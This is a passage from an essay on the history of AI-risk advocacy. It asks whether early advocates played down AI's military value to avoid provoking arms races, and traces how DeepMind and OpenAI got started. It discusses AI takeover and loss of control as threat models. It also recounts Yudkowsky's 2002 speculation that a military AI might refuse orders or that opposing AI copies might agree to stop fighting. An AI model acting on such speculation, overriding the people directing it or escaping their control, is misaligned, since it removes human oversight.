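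Most of these lawmakers were not the people whose reactions the early advocates feared. Few of them could fund a national AI programme, and a backbencher risks little by signing a statement. The assessment counted about one meeting between ControlAI and government ministers over the period, compared with at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. The lawmakers' later actions were at least consistent with the hopes of those who favour openness. In 2026 one of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI to prevent superintelligence, although Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

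ControlAI's statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that politicians in London increasingly want the government to treat it as such a threat. This differs from calling AI a weapon, since the danger comes from the machine itself. But a defence ministry that hears about a threat to national security will probably ask whether its enemies are building such a machine.

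### How terrorism became the respectable subject

By 2023, advisers who wanted to sound sensible were warning about terrorists. In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, Eli Tyre described his impressions from interviewing people who worked on AI policy while he was helping to evaluate grants. He thought that many of them argued for regulation by warning that people could use AI to develop bioweapons. They believed the warning, but he guessed that most worried more about AI taking over. They stressed bioweapons because the warning was easier to defend and officials were more likely to take it seriously.

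Tyre also found that these advisers wanted newcomers to be careful. If enthusiastic amateurs present a bold proposal badly, congressional staff may remember it as foolish and dismiss it when an established group brings it six months later. Tyre thought this danger was real, but he suspected that fear of it made everyone say the same cautious things, so officials never got used to hearing anything else.

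The head of the French think tank CeSIA described the same habit in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Almost all the think tanks whose staff discussed extinction freely with the author obscured the subject in public. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its website, which the author came to regard as a mistake. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations worried that an official who disagreed with one would dismiss all of it, and CeSIA declined to sign.

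CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, while 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". These figures show which dangers people considered normal to raise, but not how many organisations were hiding something, since many probably never believed in an AI takeover.

Twenty years earlier, extinction had been an even less respectable subject. Early advocates who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously would have done better to write about drones or unemployment than about machines that convert the solar system into computer hardware. They would therefore have had reason to avoid misalignment if they wanted to sound sensible, and to avoid military power if they feared an arms race. Their emphasis on misalignment doesn't by itself show whether they were being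 strategic, because people with much the same fears have since stressed misuse for strategic reasons.

An adviser in 2023 could also have talked about terrorism without worrying much about encouraging an AI race. A government that fears AI-assisted terrorists has a reason to restrict access to AI, but not much reason to build superhuman AI before China does.

### Who would learn of AI's power anyway

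Leake hoped that silence would leave the knowledge of AI's power mainly to careful people. Those who favour speaking out answer that companies will lobby governments about AI anyway, so silence mainly keeps governments from hearing the warnings. CeSIA's head cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of the British lawmakers she briefed knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

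This was a strong argument by 2023, but it would have been much weaker in 2005, when no company was lobbying governments about superhuman AI. If the early advocates had kept quiet about military power at that time, officials might not have heard about it from anyone for some years. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves wrote that the time for political games "has passed", which leaves open whether such games once made sense. MIRI turned to policy work after concluding that ChatGPT and other developments had made officials more willing to discuss extinction.

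Manheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, doubted that strategic silence had ever been a good idea. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.) To plan what to reveal and when, a speaker would have to predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react to the speaker and then to one another, which Manheim thought nobody could do. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good through evidence and careful reasoning, had spent years describing AI risk in cautious terms. The technology itself then drew the public's interest almost overnight, and their hedging left effective altruists less ready to make a direct case. Manheim added that the movement's efforts to build credibility had mostly helped.

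He also warned that nobody can prove it wrong to wait for a better moment, because anyone can always say the time hasn't come. Someone who is afraid to speak can therefore easily mistake that fear for prudence.

### Fear and arms control

Governments may negotiate only if they are frightened. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argued that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control, and that pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations led to the 1972 convention against biological weapons. They drew on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that people find it easier to identify evils to avoid than goods to pursue. Jonas thought fear was useful because it made people imagine the worst consequences of a technology before they had to live with them. Kritski and Almeida took the talks between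 American and Chinese officials as proof that the dangers of AI were no longer science fiction, but noted that neither country was prepared to slow down.

However, the two of them worried about people using AI in war and explicitly set aside the idea that machines might decide to exterminate humanity. Their argument therefore supports talking openly about AI as a weapon, the subject the early advocates stressed least.

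Fear also helped to start the nuclear arms race, since Szilárd's fear of a German bomb led him to seek an American one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after each had built thousands of nuclear warheads and had time to become frightened of them. If the first superhuman AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, or escaped control, there might be no time to negotiate after it was built. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it banned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

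### Which listeners matter

Defenders of reticence reply that people hear an alarming message selectively. Karnofsky feared that listeners would accept that AI was powerful and ignore the rest, and one of Soares's own examples partly supports this. In 2025 Vance, by then vice president, read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI ends up killing nearly everyone. When an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The cadets and staff Chalmers met at West Point had reasoned in much the same way. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance seemed intent on a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that he was taking the real issue seriously, and both could be right.

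A few ambitious listeners can also outweigh many cautious ones, as in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 50 officials hear a warning, and each has the power to start a national AI programme and a 3% chance of doing so in response. The chance that at least one does is 78%. Restraint requires nearly all of them to cooperate. But the same reasoning favours speaking out once several countries are already racing, because one more competitor then makes less difference and a warning might persuade some of the others to stop.

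A warning is also hard to take back. Someone who stays silent can still speak later, but a government that has grasped the military value of AI will not forget it. Speakers also can't control how others use their words. Manheim's example was "Defund the Police", a slogan that American activists adopted in 2020 partly to make milder reforms look moderate. Republicans attached it to Democrats who had never supported it, and the milder reforms suffered. Manheim meant this as a warning against clever messaging, but opponents can exploit an honest message too. A politician who wants more money for AI could quote the sentence "superhuman AI could kill everyone" and add that America had better build it before China does.

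One commenter on Soares's essay compared calls to stop AI to Iranian leftists' calls to end the Shah's regime. The commenter thought the leftists had a point, but that how the regime would end was so uncertain that they shouldn't have spread the slogan with confidence.

The two sides disagree partly about what a well-informed, selfish government would do. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a colleague, argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. AI Impacts compares the racers to chess champions at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers, because they are pursuing the wrong goal. On this view, a full explanation should make even a selfish government slow down. Defenders of reticence expect that many officials would never absorb the explanation,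 or would race anyway because they fear a rival's victory more than an accident.

Karnofsky and MIRI also disagree about the people most likely to influence the decision. Of all listeners, national security officials worried Karnofsky most, but MIRI particularly hoped to reach policy advisers with that background because it thought some of them were good at reasoning about risk. Jon Wolfsthal, who once advised an American president on nuclear weapons, seems to justify that hope, because he called on governments to take collective action after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Wolfsthal had left government, whereas Vance was in office when he read about a similar danger and thought of China.

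## What the written record shows about their motives

In a December 2013 LessWrong post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, wrote that a friend had warned him against spreading the idea of an AI arms race too widely. This is probably the most direct evidence from the early period that anyone in these circles worried about discussing the subject in public. The post was mainly about charity. Tomasik thought that governments might well be the first to build human-level general AI, and that hostility between them would lead them to take more risks. He therefore suggested that donors who did not want to fund MIRI might do some good by promoting international cooperation. Near the end, he asked whether anyone should publicise AI arms races at all.

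The friend argued that if the idea became too well known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time to prepare and to work on Friendly AI. Tomasik followed the warning with Chalmers's footnote about West Point. He left the question open but evidently took the warning seriously, since he repeated it in the summary at the top of his post.

A commenter questioned Tomasik's decision to publish an idea when one of his own open questions was whether to discuss it publicly. Another member replied that a LessWrong post was hardly a concerted effort to reach government circles. Tomasik said he had asked in two private conversations whether he should post it. The general view was that the benefits of wider discussion within the group seemed to outweigh the risk of sharing it on LessWrong. He wasn't sure that telling governments would be bad either,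 since they might limit uncontrolled competition among private developers, but he wanted people to reach a careful consensus before anyone tried it.

By 2013, some people were cautious about discussing arms races. Tomasik consulted others before acting alone, much as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had recommended in their working paper that year. He published after the people he consulted told him to go ahead. They seem to have distinguished between discussing arms races with fellow enthusiasts and raising the subject with officials. The distinction was somewhat artificial, since officials could read LessWrong too. Still, an advocate who accepted it might write freely about arms races on a forum and say little about them in a meeting with a general.

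Nobody in the discussion treated this as a settled rule. One commenter thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since most were still noticing the internet, and someone suggested in reply that this inattention should be encouraged. Someone else leaned towards wanting governments to understand catastrophic risks, but thought people should debate the question further before acting. Another member was uneasy about discussing AI research at all, because nobody could warn of AI's dangers "without bragging of their power".

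In the February 2016 version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik guessed that talking about arms races was not very risky. He reasoned that films had already made powerful AI familiar, and that describing a race made a better case for international cooperation than wishing that everyone would get along. He also wrote that only one friend had ever criticised public talk of arms races to him. This suggests that a norm against such talk was not widespread among the people he knew, although he acknowledged that nobody would hear from analysts who thought the subject too dangerous to discuss in public.

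As a fallback, he suggested that if explicit talk of AI arms races proved dangerous, advocates could promote international cooperation without explaining why, since there were many other reasons to favour it. Anyone who took that advice would have left almost no evidence of it, because a donation to a charity that opposes nuclear proliferation, for example, looks the same whether the donor is thinking about missiles or superhuman AI.

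### Muehlhauser's questions

In April 2012, while he was running the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser posted 25 strategic questions on LessWrong. In one, he asked which open problems were safe to discuss and which might be dangerous. He cited Bostrom's paper on information hazards and gave examples that ranged from theories of decision-making to "certain kinds of strategic questions, for example involving government intervention". His next question was how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race.

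Later in the list, Muehlhauser asked how people working on AI safety should deal with governments and companies, and whether they could learn from Eric Drexler's dealings with the American government. Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, had promoted machines that build things atom by atom and had also warned of their dangers. The large federal nanotechnology programme that began around 2000 mostly funded other kinds of research. Muehlhauser did not say what lesson he had in mind, but the episode would have interested anyone who wondered whether officials would listen to warnings about a technology or only to claims about its benefits.

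The list is stronger evidence than a later memory because the head of the institute wrote it at the time. He plainly thought that some strategic discussion involving governments might be hazardous. But he raised this as a question, and "government intervention" could mean regulating AI, funding it or seizing a project. He also published the question about safe topics directly above the one about arms races, and invited strangers to say which questions they could most easily make progress on. He is unlikely to have done this if he was convinced that the phrase "AI arms race" would alert governments.

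### What two people remember

Two later recollections suggest that fear of a race was common in the early 2010s, but they give different impressions of how it affected what people did. Scott Alexander, a blogger who was already writing on LessWrong in those years, recalled in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that an AI race was the big thing "all the alignment people were trying to avoid in the early 2010s". As he remembered it, the plan was for everyone to let DeepMind, as the first big AI company, go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. He said Elon Musk wrecked this plan by founding OpenAI in 2015.

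Alexander was in a good position to know the mood, but he made the remark in passing while criticising OpenAI for speeding up AI. That criticism gave him some reason to remember the earlier consensus as more complete than it was, and "all" is a strong word for a community that disagreed so often. He was also describing a race between companies. Hype about profitable AI might attract investors without interesting any defence ministry, so people could have tried to avoid such hype without ever considering AI as a weapon.

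The other recollection comes from Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the movement. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he writes that in 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they thought their campaign to raise awareness would help when it could easily inspire people to speed up the research they opposed. Both already knew the "arms race" argument and agreed that their campaign might well make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk, and neither struck him as especially interested in the question.

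Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI in 2013, had put arms races on his own list of questions the year before. He may have lost interest, or he may not have shown much to a sceptical questioner. Landau-Taylor may also remember the conversation as worse than it was. He was writing twelve years later, in an essay arguing that the movement's advocacy had backfired, and leaders shrugging off the risk would support that argument. But he also admits an important mistake of his own. He had imagined a contest with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, and what came was competition for profit between American companies.

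If he remembers correctly, the leaders knew the main argument for staying quiet and campaigned anyway. That is evidence against the idea that fear of a race determined everything they said. But he asked them about publicity for AI risk in general. They could have accepted the dangers of publicity and still thought it wise not to discuss what a state might do with superhuman AI, and he doesn't report asking about that.

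### War and conquest in print

Some people in these circles did describe AI as a weapon. In *Singularity Rising* (2012), the economist James Miller wrote that an obedient superhuman AI would be far more useful to an army than "mere atomic weapons". He argued that the first nation to build one could shut down its rivals' projects, and that rivals who understood the danger of rushing might still race because they could not trust each other to stop.

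Miller illustrated this with scenarios in which an American president addresses his generals. In one, the Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, too few for the CIA to penetrate easily. The president considers letting each country monitor the other, but realises that both would set up fake programmes, so he orders his own team to hurry. In another, he bombs Chinese laboratories that are a few months ahead, and promises China extremely good treatment after the Singularity (the creation of superhuman intelligence) if it does not strike back.

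In the most extreme scenario, he attacks China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. His advisers put the chance that a Chinese AI would wipe out humanity at 20%, and he cannot find the laboratory. He expects the war to kill over a billion people and knows that fallout and engineered diseases could eventually kill everyone else. But he is 90% confident that his own team can build an AI within 15 years that could repair the damage. Without a rival, the team could also spend a decade making that AI safe.

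The president in this scenario believes the warning about loss of control and, mainly out of fear of misalignment, concludes that he must destroy the other country's project. Anyone who stressed misalignment because it seemed less likely to provoke governments would have found the scenario awkward, since it shows how a warning about misalignment could lead to war even if nobody described AI as a weapon.

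Miller pasted these passages into the comments on Tomasik's post, beneath a discussion of whether to publicise AI arms races. One reader asked whether people there simply liked plotting wars. Another thought Miller meant the scenarios as a warning, but considered it too early to publish them and worried about how they made the group look. This reader wrote that it was hard enough to get people to take AI seriously without adding "wild apocalyptic fantasies". Neither reader raised the concern that the scenarios might influence a real president.

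The more academic writers also discussed the subject openly. Shulman and Armstrong mentioned "overwhelming military advantage" near the start of their 2011 post. Bostrom discussed arms races in *Superintelligence*, a book for general readers that reached a far larger audience. He would not have done so if he had thought any mention of a race was dangerous. According to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he argued in the book that competing teams would be unable to share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would also be unable to share what they learned about building it, so a race might slow AI down in one respect while making it less safe.

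Some people spoke directly to the military. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots* (2009), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who moved in the same circles, describes a talk he gave to an audience of whom perhaps half were uniformed officers. He had marched against the Vietnam War with his parents as a child and still generally opposed war, but he now thought that military force might be a good thing if it helped the world reach a positive Singularity. His talk suggests that people who hoped for such a future shared no rule about avoiding the military, though it isn't evidence of what Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought.

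By 2015 opposition to AI weapons had become a public campaign. In July the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the institute to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The letter warned that an arms race would be almost inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead, and many people who worried about superhuman AI signed it. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) then announced a joint response with Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. He was grateful to Wallace for publishing his arguments, because people could then discuss them "out in the open".

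The letter shows that these advocates did not avoid the whole subject of AI and war, but it is weak evidence about the narrower fear because it concerned battlefield systems, which Shulman and Armstrong had set aside as a minor matter. Someone could campaign against armed drones and still avoid telling a defence ministry that superhuman AI might let it disarm every rival.

In May 2006 Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that the first Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of government regulation. He proposed James Hughes as a speaker and suggested that treaties could restrict intelligent weapons, as they already restricted nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The Singularity Institute had little enthusiasm for regulation of any kind, which is enough to explain the omission, although the programme might have looked much the same if the organisers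 had wanted to keep weapons off it.

### Whether the emphasis came before the fear

Dates, audiences, subject matter and later behaviour can each help test how far reticence shaped what the early advocates emphasised. Dates are the easiest to check. If the advocates emphasised misalignment because they feared a race, they should already have feared one by the time they began emphasising misalignment.

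One of Yudkowsky's earliest plans, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), described how to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, ideally by 2005 and by 2010 at the latest. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely technology to wipe out humanity, and that its military use was far more likely to do so, and far more deadly, than an accident with self-replicating machines. He saw AI as the remedy, because a friendly superhuman mind could prevent such a catastrophe if it arrived in time.

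He was willing to write about future weapons. He proposed designing survival stations in space before anyone had built nanotechnological weapons, and he considered what AI researchers should preserve for the survivors of a nuclear war. He thought the prospect of nanotechnology alone might set off such a war. So he already had the idea that governments might react violently to news of a decisive technology, but he applied it to nanotechnology, while with AI he worried that progress would be too slow.

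Within about two years Yudkowsky had shifted his attention to misalignment, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Others were already thinking about military AI. In a 2000 post to the extropians list, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, FWP asked what it would mean if armed forces were in an AI race. FWP imagined machines that could learn better than humans and work on military science 24 hours a day, then wondered whether this was only a distant fantasy. Regular readers of the list could therefore have known about the idea of an AI arms race while Yudkowsky was working out his new priorities.

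However, Tomasik's friend described a more specific fear, that talking about a race would cause one. Chalmers came close to expressing this fear in his 2010 footnote, but the friend's warning in 2013 appears to be the first clear written statement of it. By then Yudkowsky had been stressing misalignment for twelve years. Bostrom had also described the danger from superintelligence as a programming mistake in 2002, when he still hoped that superintelligence would come early.

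This is strong evidence that the emphasis began with beliefs about risk, but it does not show why the emphasis lasted. The Oxford institute took up AI as a main subject around 2010 or 2011, after Shulman had written about arms control and at about the time Chalmers reported his conversations at West Point. Its researchers could have inherited the emphasis and kept it partly for a different reason. People may also have feared a race for years before anyone wrote about it, particularly if they thought writing about it was unwise.

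### Whether they spoke more freely among themselves

If the early advocates were holding back in public, their private conversations should show it. The best substitute for those conversations is SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started for people comfortable with very strange ideas about the future. Its archive was public, but members wrote for one another and did not have to impress academics or officials.

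Early AI-risk advocates talked casually about weapons. In March 2001, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales imagined a machine gun that would time its shots to hit enemies and miss friends. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, replied that the limits on new weapons were mostly physical. He said that even the fastest American systems then in testing used old, slow processors, because moving parts could not keep up with faster ones. He also asked how such a gun would handle an enemy who wore the wrong uniform or hid his weapon. He expected machines to advise humans, who would still pull the trigger. Neither man suggested that the subject was dangerous to discuss, though a smart machine gun would not determine who ruled the world.

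Yudkowsky addressed military AI at more length in June 2002, after another member, Stephen Reed, had argued that researchers could build a Friendly AI on a military project. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he would have liked to call this too dangerous to consider, but his theory did not support that conclusion. He thought that if researchers honestly believed a war was just, their young AI could fight in it without moral damage. If they were wrong, the AI should grow up, say "Oops" and get over it. He emphasised that he did not plan to build military AI himself.

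Yudkowsky worried that commanders would want an obedient tool. He suspected that if an AI began to develop moral judgement and refused to fight in a particular war, an army would treat the refusal as a fault and force the AI to obey, which would ruin its ability to correct its own moral errors. He said that his own institute would celebrate a comparable refusal, such as an advertising program declining to promote cigarettes. He suggested that if two opposing armies used copies of the same AI and the copies could talk to each other, at least one would probably stop fighting. He asked whether anyone could explain this to a general, and said that he didn't know because he was outside the military.

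Yudkowsky could easily have warned his own supporters here about governments racing for military AI, but he worried instead about how an AI's goals might go wrong. He also declined to use a convenient argument because he thought it was false. Both choices fit the view that he sincerely considered misalignment the larger danger. But he was discussing young AI systems that could advise commanders or control weapons, and he did not consider what a state might do with a mature, superhuman one.

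Much less evidence comes from private conversations. Tomasik reports his friend's warning and two consultations, and Landau-Taylor reports two leaders who seemed untroubled. These accounts support different conclusions, and none allows a comparison between what someone told colleagues and what the same person told the public. Letters to large donors, minutes of board meetings or emails between Oxford and California about what to leave out of a paper would be far more useful. Without them, this test mainly shows that the early advocates' informal writing had much the same emphasis as their published work.

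### What they were discreet about

Yudkowsky set out a policy of discretion in 1999 because he was worried about public opposition and regulation. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he imagined that on the easiest and safest path to superhuman AI, rich supporters in Silicon Valley would fund the work, politicians would not interfere, television would ignore it, and people who feared technology would be worrying about something else. He thought that perhaps the project should be finished without ever becoming a public issue, if that was possible. He was prepared to move the work abroad or underground if a government banned it.

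Yudkowsky thought an article for newcomers should leave out the most shocking ideas, such as superhuman minds rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule, while websites for committed readers could include everything. Writers could omit things but must not lie, and someone who later read the whole story should not feel that the introduction had deceived them. These rules would allow a writer to keep quiet about weapons, but Yudkowsky was trying to avoid frightening people with the strangeness of what he expected.

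Yudkowsky wrote that a few plausible laws could force the project to leave the United States, but he saw "no need to be more specific" about them. This is a rare documented case of an early advocate keeping an idea from governments because of what they might do with it. But his fear that officials would stop AI is separate from the fear of Tomasik's friend, who worried that they would speed it up.

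The same document is hard to reconcile with a general norm of secrecy. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers around the world to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and he wanted the institute to publish its employees' salaries. He argued that secrecy usually benefits only the people who hold the secret, and that if his supporters did not spread the idea of the Singularity, someone else would. In 2018, MIRI adopted almost the opposite policy when it decided to keep most of its results private. The norm of discretion about dangerous ideas must therefore have developed after the institute began. By the time Muehlhauser cited Bostrom's paper on it in 2012, the emphasis on misalignment was more than a decade old.

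The later remarks about discretion mostly concern AI's power in general. Alexander remembered people wanting to avoid hype, and the uneasy commenter on Tomasik's post thought any warning about AI would also advertise it. This kind of discretion cannot explain why the early advocates wrote more about misalignment than about misuse, because it applies to both. Anyone who opposed telling people how powerful AI could become would have objected to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as much as to a book about AI and war.

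The reader who disliked Miller's scenarios also favored restraint to protect the group's reputation. That concern could have discouraged writers from describing nuclear attacks on China even if they didn't fear starting a race. But extinction by a misaligned machine sounded just as wild to most people at the time, so it doesn't explain the emphasis very well either. Tomasik's friend gave the only argument that would specifically discourage talk of AI as a source of power for states.

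### What changed once governments were racing

By about 2017 governments were openly competing to lead in AI, but Yudkowsky's emphasis did not change. In 2025 he and Soares still argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it, because it would be misaligned. If he had stressed misalignment mainly to keep governments from noticing AI's military value, he could have talked much more about that value once they were competing. Instead, he still said that the winner of a race would lose control of the AI.

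Others began to write more about states. In 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and longtime LessWrong contributor, challenged people who favoured an American race for AI to explain what would happen after they won. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposed that the United States reached general human-level AI a year or two before China, and asked what good that would do if it then stood by while China caught up. A country that wanted to keep its lead would have to use that lead against its rival, so answering the question means discussing the kind of power that reticent advocates would have left unmentioned. By 2025 some people concerned about AI risk were publishing whole strategies for deterring rival states and keeping AI weapons from terrorists.

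This change could have happened because writers had been holding back and then stopped, or because they were responding to events. By 2024, governments were spending heavily on AI and politicians were calling for new Manhattan Projects, so even someone who had never thought about discretion would have written more about states than in 2008. Many of the people writing in 2024 were also newcomers, and their work is not evidence of Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's motives in 2008. A better test would compare what the same people wrote before and after 2017, but Shulman, the obvious first choice, was already discussing arms races in 2009.

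Neither Alexander nor Landau-Taylor describes an agreement among early advocates to keep quiet about AI as a weapon. Alexander remembers a shared wish to avoid hype, and Landau-Taylor remembers leaders who knew the danger of publicity and went ahead anyway. If several advocates had made such an agreement, one might expect at least one of them to have said so by now, since keeping it secret no longer protects anything. Individuals may still have privately cut a paragraph or changed the subject, as Tomasik's friend might have advised, and never thought it worth mentioning.

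## What companies and governments did once they believed AI was powerful

Tomasik's friend predicted that governments would start racing sooner if people talked about AI as a source of power for states. The advice to stay quiet also assumed that talking about misalignment was safer. Companies and governments have since come to believe that AI is powerful, and their behaviour is a rough test of both ideas.

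Any account of why companies and governments acted is rough. They may have listened to the advocates, seen AI systems do impressive things, or already been rivals who treated AI as one more thing to compete over. Often all of these happened within a year or two of each other.

### The first money for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, when few investors would consider the idea. Legg largely agreed with the warnings about AI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

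Landau-Taylor traces DeepMind's early funding to the Singularity Institute's circle. Thiel, already a donor to the institute, met a DeepMind founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on AI risk, also invested early. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce the founders to their first funder. He and Soares confirm the introduction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and list it among the effects of their institute's work that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret".

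Military power does not seem to have been part of AI's appeal to DeepMind's founders. Google bought the company in January 2014, and Hassabis later told the journalist Steven Levy that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. The founders had evidently thought about weapons and did not want to help build them, and they continued to work on general AI.

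In December 2013, before the sale, DeepMind's researchers also described a program that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Elon Musk may have helped to prompt Google's purchase by bragging to Google's co-founder Larry Page about his own investment in the company. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. According to the review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The advocates were therefore directly involved in the first investment, but probably had much less influence on Google's decision.

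### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The people who started OpenAI had read the warnings and repeated them in public. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As the NonZero Newsletter points out, he worried that such a machine might choose to discard the human species, and in the same year he hoped it might help people upload themselves and live forever in computers.

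In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid roughly as they would at a start-up. He thought he could recruit many of the best 50 people.

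Altman did not dispute the danger, but he also believed that nobody could prevent AI and that the wrong developer was leading. He therefore treated the danger as a reason to build AI rather than a reason for caution. The people Chalmers met at West Point had reasoned the same way about foreign powers. Altman chose a weapons programme as his comparison, but he took from it only the idea of a concentrated group of talented people working in a hurry. This is close to what Bostrom had called a template hazard.

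Another email, in the collection of court exhibits called The Tech Emails Files, describes the proposed mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The warning about loss of control had become a rule within an organisation that aimed to build general AI first.

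According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and his co-founders recorded his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In emails that Fortune (2024) reported, Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment instead, so as not to sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

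No general or defence ministry was involved in these events, but a dictatorship by whoever builds AI first is very close to what early advocates meant by a decisive advantage, with a company in place of a state. The founders could have found that idea in *Superintelligence*, which discusses it alongside misaligned goals. Because they had heard about both, their case is a poor test of what happens when people hear about misalignment alone. It does show that the claim that AI would be powerful was enough to start a competition without any talk of weapons, provided that the listeners already distrusted somebody.

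### Altman's compliment and Yudkowsky's verdict

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

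Altman's claim deserves some skepticism. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's approaching death, and Smoking Robot interpreted Altman's compliment as retaliation. Altman was also under attack for racing to build AI, which gave him some interest in sharing the responsibility with his critics. Still, he was speaking about a decision he had made himself, and his claim about DeepMind agrees with what Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote.

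Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought the people who hoped to build general AI had begun to cooperate before the launch, and that Musk turned the subject into a quarrel about which monkey would get a poisoned banana. Yudkowsky was blaming the framing of AI as a competition rather than the warning about AI. That was convenient for him, because he had supplied much of the warning, but it also fits the emails, in which Google comes up more readily than any technical problem of control.

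The belief that general AI was possible also helped OpenAI recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman was asked how the company had attracted so many leading researchers with less money than its competitors. He answered that "the pitch was just come build AGI". That pitch was heretical at the time, and he thought this was why it attracted original thinkers and put off everybody else. For most of the preceding decade, the early advocates had been among the few people willing to say in public that general AI was possible and would matter more than anything else.

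### Whether the advocacy backfired

Landau-Taylor argues from these histories that the advocates spread the belief that superhuman AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and that software entrepreneurs acted on it. He calls the outcome a series of own goals and compares it to environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which led to the building of coal plants. In January 2015 Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI, and both signed an open letter on AI safety. Within a year they had co-founded OpenAI.

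Much of his evidence concerns money and staff. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky led, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky received a seat on its board. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing concern about alignment as a reason. From 2015 the leaders of AI laboratories spoke and recruited at conferences for effective altruists, and prominent advocates began to criticise the laboratories openly only in 2022. In these cases advocates chose to support particular companies, usually in the hope of influencing them. The same grants and recruits would have helped the companies nearly as much if the movement had published nothing for the public, so they are little evidence about the dangers of publicity.

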